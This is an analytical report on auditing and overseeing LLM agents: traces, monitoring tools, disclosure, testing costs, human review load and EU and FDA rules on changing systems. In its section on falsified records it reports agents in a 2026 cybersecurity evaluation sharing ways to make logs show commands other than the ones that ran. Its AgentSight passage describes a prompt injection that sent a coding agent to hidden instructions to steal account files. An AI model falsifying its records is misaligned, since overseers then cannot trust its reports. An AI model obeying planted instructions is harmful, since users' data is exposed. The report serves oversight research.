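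Traces can make an agent's failures much easier to diagnose. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, gives an example from Anthropic. Users complained that the company's research agent missed information that was easy to find, and the developers couldn't tell whether the agent was writing poor search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Once they added tracing to the live system, they could locate the failures and fix their causes.

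But rerunning an agent is less informative than rerunning an ordinary program, because the same input can lead to different actions. A trace also records what the model received but not which part of it affected the answer. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Hagar found that a memory naming a right-leaning publisher raised the share of answers that cited it among the first three sources from 24% to 78%. If the memory never made the model drop the publisher, about three in ten of the answers that cited it with the memory would have done so without it, and an auditor can't tell from a trace whether a given answer is one of them. To measure the memory's usual effect, the auditor has to run the agent many times with and without it, which can be expensive.

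Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Traces can also show the wrong author for a message. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own instructions in messages labelled as the user's. Both also sometimes insert a reply, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", that the model never wrote. An auditor who trusts the labels could blame a user for an instruction that the harness added.

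Agents may also falsify records. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared ways to make their records show different commands from the ones that ran. Gertler and colleagues report that an independent investigation found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. They recommend storing records where the agent can't write, and comparing them with observations from outside the agent.

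AgentSight makes such observations. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built it to watch an agent from the operating system, without changing the agent's code. It works in four steps:

1. It captures the text that passes between the agent and its model, outside the encryption that protects it on the network.
2. It records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.
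3. It links the two records by checking which program started which, what happened within a fraction of a second of a reply, and whether a file name or command in the reply appears in the action that followed.
4. A second model reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

In one test, a project's README sent a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions to steal a file of account details. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model recognised the attack. Running AgentSight made the agent about 2.9% slower on average, though Zheng and colleagues measured only three tasks, with three runs each.

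As Ge and colleagues point out, AgentSight's links are educated guesses. An action that closely follows a reply may have had another cause. The evaluation consisted of three case studies, so it doesn't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

The amount of material is also a problem. In another of the case studies, where six coding agents worked together, 3,153 events remained even after merging. DiLLS tries to make long traces easier to read by using a language model to summarise a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the individual operations.

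Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DiLLS with 12 people who had built multi-agent systems. Each person had 20 minutes to find out what went wrong in one failed run using DiLLS, and 20 minutes to diagnose another using a plain chronological log.

| Result | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the findings, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people examining a run found | 20% | 58% |

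These results are encouraging, but Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they couldn't tell how many of the reported failures were real. A misleading summary could also make people report more failures, feel more confident and agree with one another. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's summaries may contain mistakes, and they asked participants to support their findings with evidence from the run.

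The participants also knew that each run had failed, whereas an auditor of a working system may first have to find, say, three bad runs among ten thousand. The participants didn't try to repair anything, so the study doesn't show whether they had found the true causes.

Ge and colleagues found similar gaps across the field: controlled tests of diagnostic tools are common, but there is much less evidence from everyday engineering work. AgentTrace, a tool that ranks likely causes, was tested on 550 artificial failures, each with a single cause. Anthropic's clearing bug was messier, since two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

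### Why people built it that way

Agent developers can explain their changes in commit messages and code reviews, as programmers can, and can also write the reason for an instruction beside it in the same plain language. But Paixão and colleagues found that only 48% of the changes to four agents' instruction stacks came with a reason for the new wording.

Review seems to prompt developers to explain their changes. They gave no reason for 38% of the changes they made without a pull request, compared with 7% of those that went through one. Changes that skip review may also be smaller, which could explain part of the difference.

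Suppose an auditor discovers that the retailer's agent has broken the rule "never change an address after dispatch". The auditor can't tell from the rule's wording how serious the breach is. It may be serious if the fraud team added the rule because thieves were redirecting parcels, but harmless if a programmer added it because an older model kept garbling addresses.

The auditor has a similar problem if the rule has disappeared. Someone may have weighed the risk of fraud and accepted it, or may have deleted the rule as clutter without knowing what it was for. The auditor can question the first decision, but the second suggests that the retailer has lost control of its safeguards. Nobody can properly test whether the rule works without a stated purpose. A test might confirm that the agent refuses to change addresses after dispatch, but the thieves may have started asking before dispatch.

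An auditor can sometimes rebuild missing records from a trace or a backup, but a reason nobody wrote down exists only in people's memories. The auditor can ask the person who made the change, though that person may have left or forgotten.

### What developers tell the public

An auditor inside the company may have access to all these records. Researchers, journalists and most customers depend on what developers choose to publish.

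*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the index, examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

| What developers provided | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Open source code for the agent's framework or harness | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
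| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for businesses had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests.

Open code and safety reporting don't always go together. Claude Code's source is closed, but it was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. A reader could learn how Anthropic had tested it but couldn't see how its harness worked.

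An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. A developer may keep good records and show them to customers under contract. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections, and some developers may have published more since. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. But the two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so we can't tell from them whether disclosure improved.

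Sometimes no single company could answer all of an auditor's questions. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as joint products of the platform that supplies them and the customer that configures them. The customer can't inspect the model and may use the agent in ways the platform didn't foresee. The record for the retailer's agent might be split among the model vendor, the harness vendor and the retailer.

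The EU's AI Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems, in the form of technical documentation and automatic logging. But Gertler and colleagues found no law that sets out a common record for harnesses. They think large buyers and the organisers of benchmark rankings are most likely to bring about such a record, by refusing agents that don't provide it.

### Plain language and machine readers

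In one respect, an agent should be easier to audit than old software. Many of its rules are written in ordinary prose, so the retailer's returns manager can read them and notice that the refund deadline is wrong. She would have little chance of finding the same mistake in a COBOL program.

But she can't be sure that the agent will do what the rule says. Researchers have tested whether agents follow instructions, with mixed results, but they don't seem to have tested whether people without programming experience can predict an agent's behaviour by reading its instructions. She would also have a lot to read, since Qwen Code's latest opening request contains 125,000 characters, or about 20,000 words. And coding agents don't generally show users the assembled text, so the manager would need someone to capture it for her.

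There is better evidence that AI models can do some of the reading. Paixão and colleagues had a model sort 349,404 pieces of instruction text by purpose. On a sample that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 93.4% of the time.

They also had a model find the commits behind changes in the instruction stacks. Searching for the changed words often wouldn't work, because a programmer can switch the agent to a different set of instructions by editing one line of code. Reviewers checked 798 of the links the model made between changes and their sources, and 795 were correct.

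Both were narrow tasks with answers that people could check. An auditor who uses a model to trace a rule to a commit can learn who added it and when, and perhaps whom to ask. If the commit message is only "update prompt", the model can generate a plausible reason for the rule, but that reason is a guess rather than a record of the developer's thinking.

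## How does the cost of oversight rise as the system changes?

An agent that passes an audit in March may be a different system by April, so someone has to keep checking it. Teams test new versions, people review the changes and the agent's actions, and for some uses the law or company policy requires a new assessment. The costs of testing, review and assessment depend on different things, so they don't necessarily rise together.

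### What it costs to test a release

A simple model of the testing cost over some period is

C = R × s × T × c

where R is the number of releases, s is the share of the test set that the team reruns for an average release, T is the number of attempts in the full set, and c is the cost of one attempt.

The Qwen Code study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues provides figures for a rough estimate of the tokens needed to test releases. A full evaluation of one of the latest releases runs 50 tasks twice, at about 668,000 tokens per run, for a total of about 66.8 million tokens. Testing every release, at ten a week, would take about 668 million tokens a week. Testing only the stable releases, about one and a half a week, would take about 100 million.

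GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per task with mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's tests. At that rate, an evaluation of 100 attempts would cost roughly $136, and ten evaluations a week would cost $1,360, about what a programmer on $70,000 a year earns in a week. Cost may explain why volunteers don't run such evaluations automatically, but it's not a very convincing explanation for a company the size of Alibaba.

The trouble is that a test this small only detects large drops in quality, because 12.3% of results changed even between two runs of the same release. If two equally good releases each make n attempts at the same tasks, the gap between their scores will exceed

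g ≈ 1.96 × √(0.123 ÷ n)

only about one time in twenty. Halving g therefore takes four times as many attempts:

| Gap that stands out from chance | Attempts per release | Tokens per release | Cost at $1.36 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 points | 100 | 67 million | $136 |
| About 3.5 points | 400 | 267 million | $544 |
| About 1 point | 4,900 | 3.3 billion | $6,664 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a release that is really worse by the amount in the first column would show a gap that large only about half the time. A team would need a large budget to catch every one-point drop in every nightly build, but a small one is enough if it only wants to avoid disasters.

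### Why the bill grows

The number of tokens needed to run the same tests rose by about 70% as Qwen Code changed. Longer tasks raise the cost further. Because the harness keeps resending the conversation, a run of 20 turns sends nearly four times as much text as a run of 10 if each turn adds the same amount. Vendors often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the extra cost. Failed attempts in the Qwen Code study used an average of 698,000 tokens, compared with 259,000 for successful ones, perhaps because the model kept editing and testing without getting closer to a solution. As models improve, they solve nearly all the easy tasks, so those tasks stop showing differences between versions. Developers then have to replace them with harder tasks, which usually take longer.

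New tools and rules need new tests. Suppose the retailer writes one test for each of its three monthly additions and reruns all the tests every month. It runs 3 tests in January and 36 in December, or 234 over the year. In the second year it runs 666, nearly three times as many, although the staff add tools and rules at the same pace. These tests check each addition separately and don't cover pairs that might interact.

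A harness that supports several models also needs the same tests for each one. With three models, the 668 million tokens a week become 2 billion. A vendor's update to a model requires another round of tests even if nobody has changed the harness.

How much of the test set a team must rerun after changing a system depends mainly on how tightly its agents are coupled. In the insurance workflow that Hydari and colleagues describe, separate agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another, so a change to one step could require the company to revalidate the whole chain. They recommend redesigning such workflows so that agents work in parallel where possible. The company would then have less to recheck after changing the home-insurance agent.

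### Ways to test less

A team could try ten tasks once on each of the ten weekly builds and run the full 100 attempts only on stable releases. This would use about 167 million tokens a week, a quarter of what running the full test on every build would use. The short test would still catch the largest jumps in token use.

Another option is to test once a week and search backwards if something has gone wrong. If there have been ten builds since the last good result, the team can test one in the middle, rule out half the candidates and repeat. This finds the build that caused the problem in at most four more evaluations, provided that a single build caused it and the drop in performance is large enough to detect reliably. By then, users may have had the faulty version for a week.

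Teams can also test changes more thoroughly when they are more likely to cause trouble. For Qwen Code, that would mean running the full evaluation whenever someone edits the code that formats requests for the model or compresses the conversation. But the evidence that these components are the riskiest is weak, so a sensible team would still test a few randomly chosen changes that seem safe.

The cheapest checks don't use a model. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without mentioning where the employee is leaving from. The booking agent defaults to head office and books a flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, a few lines of code can detect a blank field and stop the booking. This check costs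 almost nothing to run, however many other tools the company adds, but it can't verify that an entry such as "Melbourne" is correct.

Hydari and colleagues recommend combining such checks with a fixed set of important requests and unusual cases, which the team reruns before each release. Human reviewers or a second model then score the results. This approach saves money only while the set stays small. If the team adds a case after every failure and never removes any, the set will grow much as context files do.

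### A debt and a running cost

Hydari and colleagues use the term *stochastic tax* for the recurring cost of keeping an agent's variable behaviour within acceptable limits. The company pays this tax every month, whereas agentic technical debt builds up over time and can increase the tax.

They propose tracking the average tax per completed transaction:

average tax = (evaluation + monitoring + retries + escalation to staff + revalidation + delay + tokens + security) ÷ completed transactions

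Suppose the retailer spends $5,000 on these things in a month when its agent completes 10,000 requests, so the tax is 50 cents per request. The total includes $2,500 for staff who take over difficult conversations and $600 for retesting after changes. The retailer then adds two refund rules that confuse the agent. The next month, staff costs rise to $4,000 and retesting costs to $1,100. If nothing else changes, the tax rises to 70 cents per request. The manager can see that something has become harder to control and that staffing and retesting are the costs to look at first.

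The average can also be misleading. If the number of requests doubles to 20,000 and the total cost rises to $8,000, the tax falls to 40 cents even though the retailer is paying 60% more. A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out the harm from mistakes nobody catches, so the retailer could lower its tax immediately by firing the people who check refunds.

The formula also doesn't show how much of the tax comes from debt. To estimate that, the retailer would have to clean up the agent and measure how much the tax fell while the number and type of requests stayed about the same. Hydari and colleagues don't report the tax for any real company, so their framework can't show whether it rises as agents age.

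### How much can people review?

People review the changes that developers make to a harness, and some also review what the agent does. For changes, the Qwen Code study has data on how long pull requests waited:

| Project | Pull requests per day | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 32 | 43 minutes |
| Gemini CLI | 22 | 4 hours |
| Codex | 13 | 3 hours |
| OpenCode | 9 | 3 hours |
| OpenHands CLI | 2.5 | 4 hours |
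| Qwen Code | 2.3 | 18 hours |
| GitHub CLI | 1.1 | 39 hours |

Ben Sghaier and colleagues call the harness teams' reviews "near-instantaneous" and suggest that AI reviewers may be part of the reason. But quick review doesn't seem specific to agents, since VS Code's reviews were faster than any harness team's, and it handled more pull requests a day.

These times are also a poor measure of effort. A reviewer may spend three minutes or the full three hours on a change that waits three hours. The study gives one median for each project over the whole period, so we can't tell whether reviewers were falling behind as the harnesses grew.

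Reviewing actions is harder to keep up with because an agent can act much faster than a person can read. Reid and colleagues describe *oversight saturation*, in which agents produce more decisions than their reviewers can properly examine. Suppose the retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and asks a supervisor to approve a tenth of them. At two minutes each, the 200 requests take nearly seven hours. If new tools double the number of actions, the supervisor must either let a queue build up or spend only one minute on each request, which the log would still record as approved by a person.

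The load can rise even if the retailer changes nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers may start dealing with customers' own agents. A person might ask twice where a parcel is, while a badly configured agent could ask every minute.

Hydari and colleagues suggest limiting approvals with a traffic-light system. An agent may carry out "green" actions, such as sorting support tickets, without asking, and "yellow" ones, such as scheduling payments, within set limits. A person must approve "red" ones, such as writing to a live database. At the retailer, looking up an order might be green, a refund below $50 yellow and a change of address red.

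This should leave the supervisor more time for the actions that matter. But someone has to classify every new tool, and a limit on each action may not limit the total. An agent that can refund $49 without permission can do so a thousand times, so the retailer also needs a daily cap.

Reid et al. and Hydari et al. reason about review load but don't measure it. Approval rates alone wouldn't be enough to measure approval fatigue, because a supervisor might approve 98% of requests out of boredom or because 98% are fine. Researchers could instead plant some requests that a careful person would refuse and record how many the supervisor catches on quiet and busy days.

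### When EU law requires a new assessment

A legal assessment can cost far more than a test run, but European law requires one for relatively few agents. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing people's credit and assisting in surgery. An agent that fixes bugs or answers questions about parcels would normally fall outside these rules.

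The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, regardless of how many lines changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

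One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then changes it:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Use it for internal promotions too, feed it performance reviews and let it analyse videos of candidates | Probably |
| Use it for every job the company advertises | Unclear |
| Retrain it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between groups of applicants |
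| Change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, even though the code stays the same |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends largely on whether the original assessment covered this |

If the retailer itself makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the changed system and takes on the provider's duties. A small edit could therefore shift a large cost from the vendor to the retailer.

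The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification under Article 96, and was still preparing them in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that future guidance should cover new tools, changes to the harness, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, though he doesn't claim that every such change is substantial. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in which changes count as substantial.

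A new assessment can reuse some earlier tests. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. As with ordinary testing, this saves the most work when the system's parts are well separated. It helps less with a system prompt, because an edit to one line could affect any answer.

There is also an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and documented them. An agent that writes its own memories arguably continues to learn in this sense. The page's text predates amendments made in 2026, so some details of the procedure may have changed, but the amending law leaves the definition of substantial modification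 as it was (Council of the EU, 2026).

Companies don't have to follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems yet. The rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for these systems had appeared.

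General-purpose models have a separate test. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes Commission guidelines under which a company that modifies an existing model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Editing a harness involves no training, so it wouldn't meet that test however much it changed the agent's behaviour.

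For a high-risk harness with ten releases a week, the law could require no new assessments in a year or several in a month, depending on what changes. But the team has to decide whether each change is substantial. If that takes 15 minutes per release, it adds up to 130 hours a year, not counting the assessments themselves. The team should also compare the current version with the one it originally assessed. Ten updates that each make the tool 0.3 points less accurate for older applicants may all look like routine maintenance, but together they reduce its accuracy for those applicants by 3 points.

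Chains of AI systems are even harder to oversee. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first system's vendor improves its estimates for elderly patients, as its approved plan allows. The second system then receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified either system, so perhaps neither vendor has to reassess how the two work together.

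### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit way to deal with medical software that keeps changing. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again each time.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe the changes they plan, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should be specific, and the manufacturer must be able to test them. For example, a company might plan to use images from new hospitals to retrain a program that reads X-rays, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one.

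Under such a plan, a harness for a medical device could in principle change several times a week, as long as every change fits the description and passes the tests. The company saves on applications but still has to run the protocol for each change, so the cost shifts from legal work to testing.

The plan works best when developers know what they will want to change. They can promise to update a list of drug names every Monday, but they can't easily describe a vendor's next model or a tool that nobody has thought of yet. A plan that allowed "any improvement to the prompt" would avoid this difficulty, but the FDA would hardly know what it was authorising.

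EU providers face a similar choice. Schnurr notes that they can decide how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad one takes more work at first, since the provider has to show that the system is safe across everything it covers, but fewer later changes fall outside it. Most agents need neither kind of approval, but their developers could still decide in advance which edits they may release after automatic tests and which need a person to sign off.

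### Could cheaper oversight keep up?

Oversight may get cheaper faster than agents grow. A fall of about 42% in the price per token would offset the extra tokens that Qwen Code's tests came to need. If a team needs twice as many tests each year but each test costs a quarter of what it did the year before, its testing bill halves every year.

AI models can also do some of the reading. Researchers have already used them to check system prompts for conflicts and trace instructions to their source. A team could have a model examine every change, which no human reviewer would have time to do thoroughly.

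However, people still have to check the alarms that automatic review raises. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 are harmful. A model that catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise 116 alarms, of which 18 are real. People then check 116 changes instead of 1,000, but if the number of changes doubles, so does the number of alarms, unless the model becomes more accurate. And when about five in six alarms are false, people may stop taking them seriously, as Knight Capital's staff did with their automatic emails.

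A second reviewing model may miss the same faults as the first. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting one another. If two reviewers each miss half of all faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss a quarter. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds cost but catches nothing more. A model from a different company may help, although its training could have left it with some of the same weaknesses.

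The optimistic case therefore needs evidence of how many harmful changes automatic reviewers catch in everyday work, when nobody has told them there is anything to find. Falling prices alone don't establish that. The pessimistic case needs a record of what one team spent on testing, review and reassessment over several years, and of the faults that got through. The Qwen Code study covers less than a year and shows a rising cost per test for one harness with one old model. It doesn't measure the cost of the people involved.
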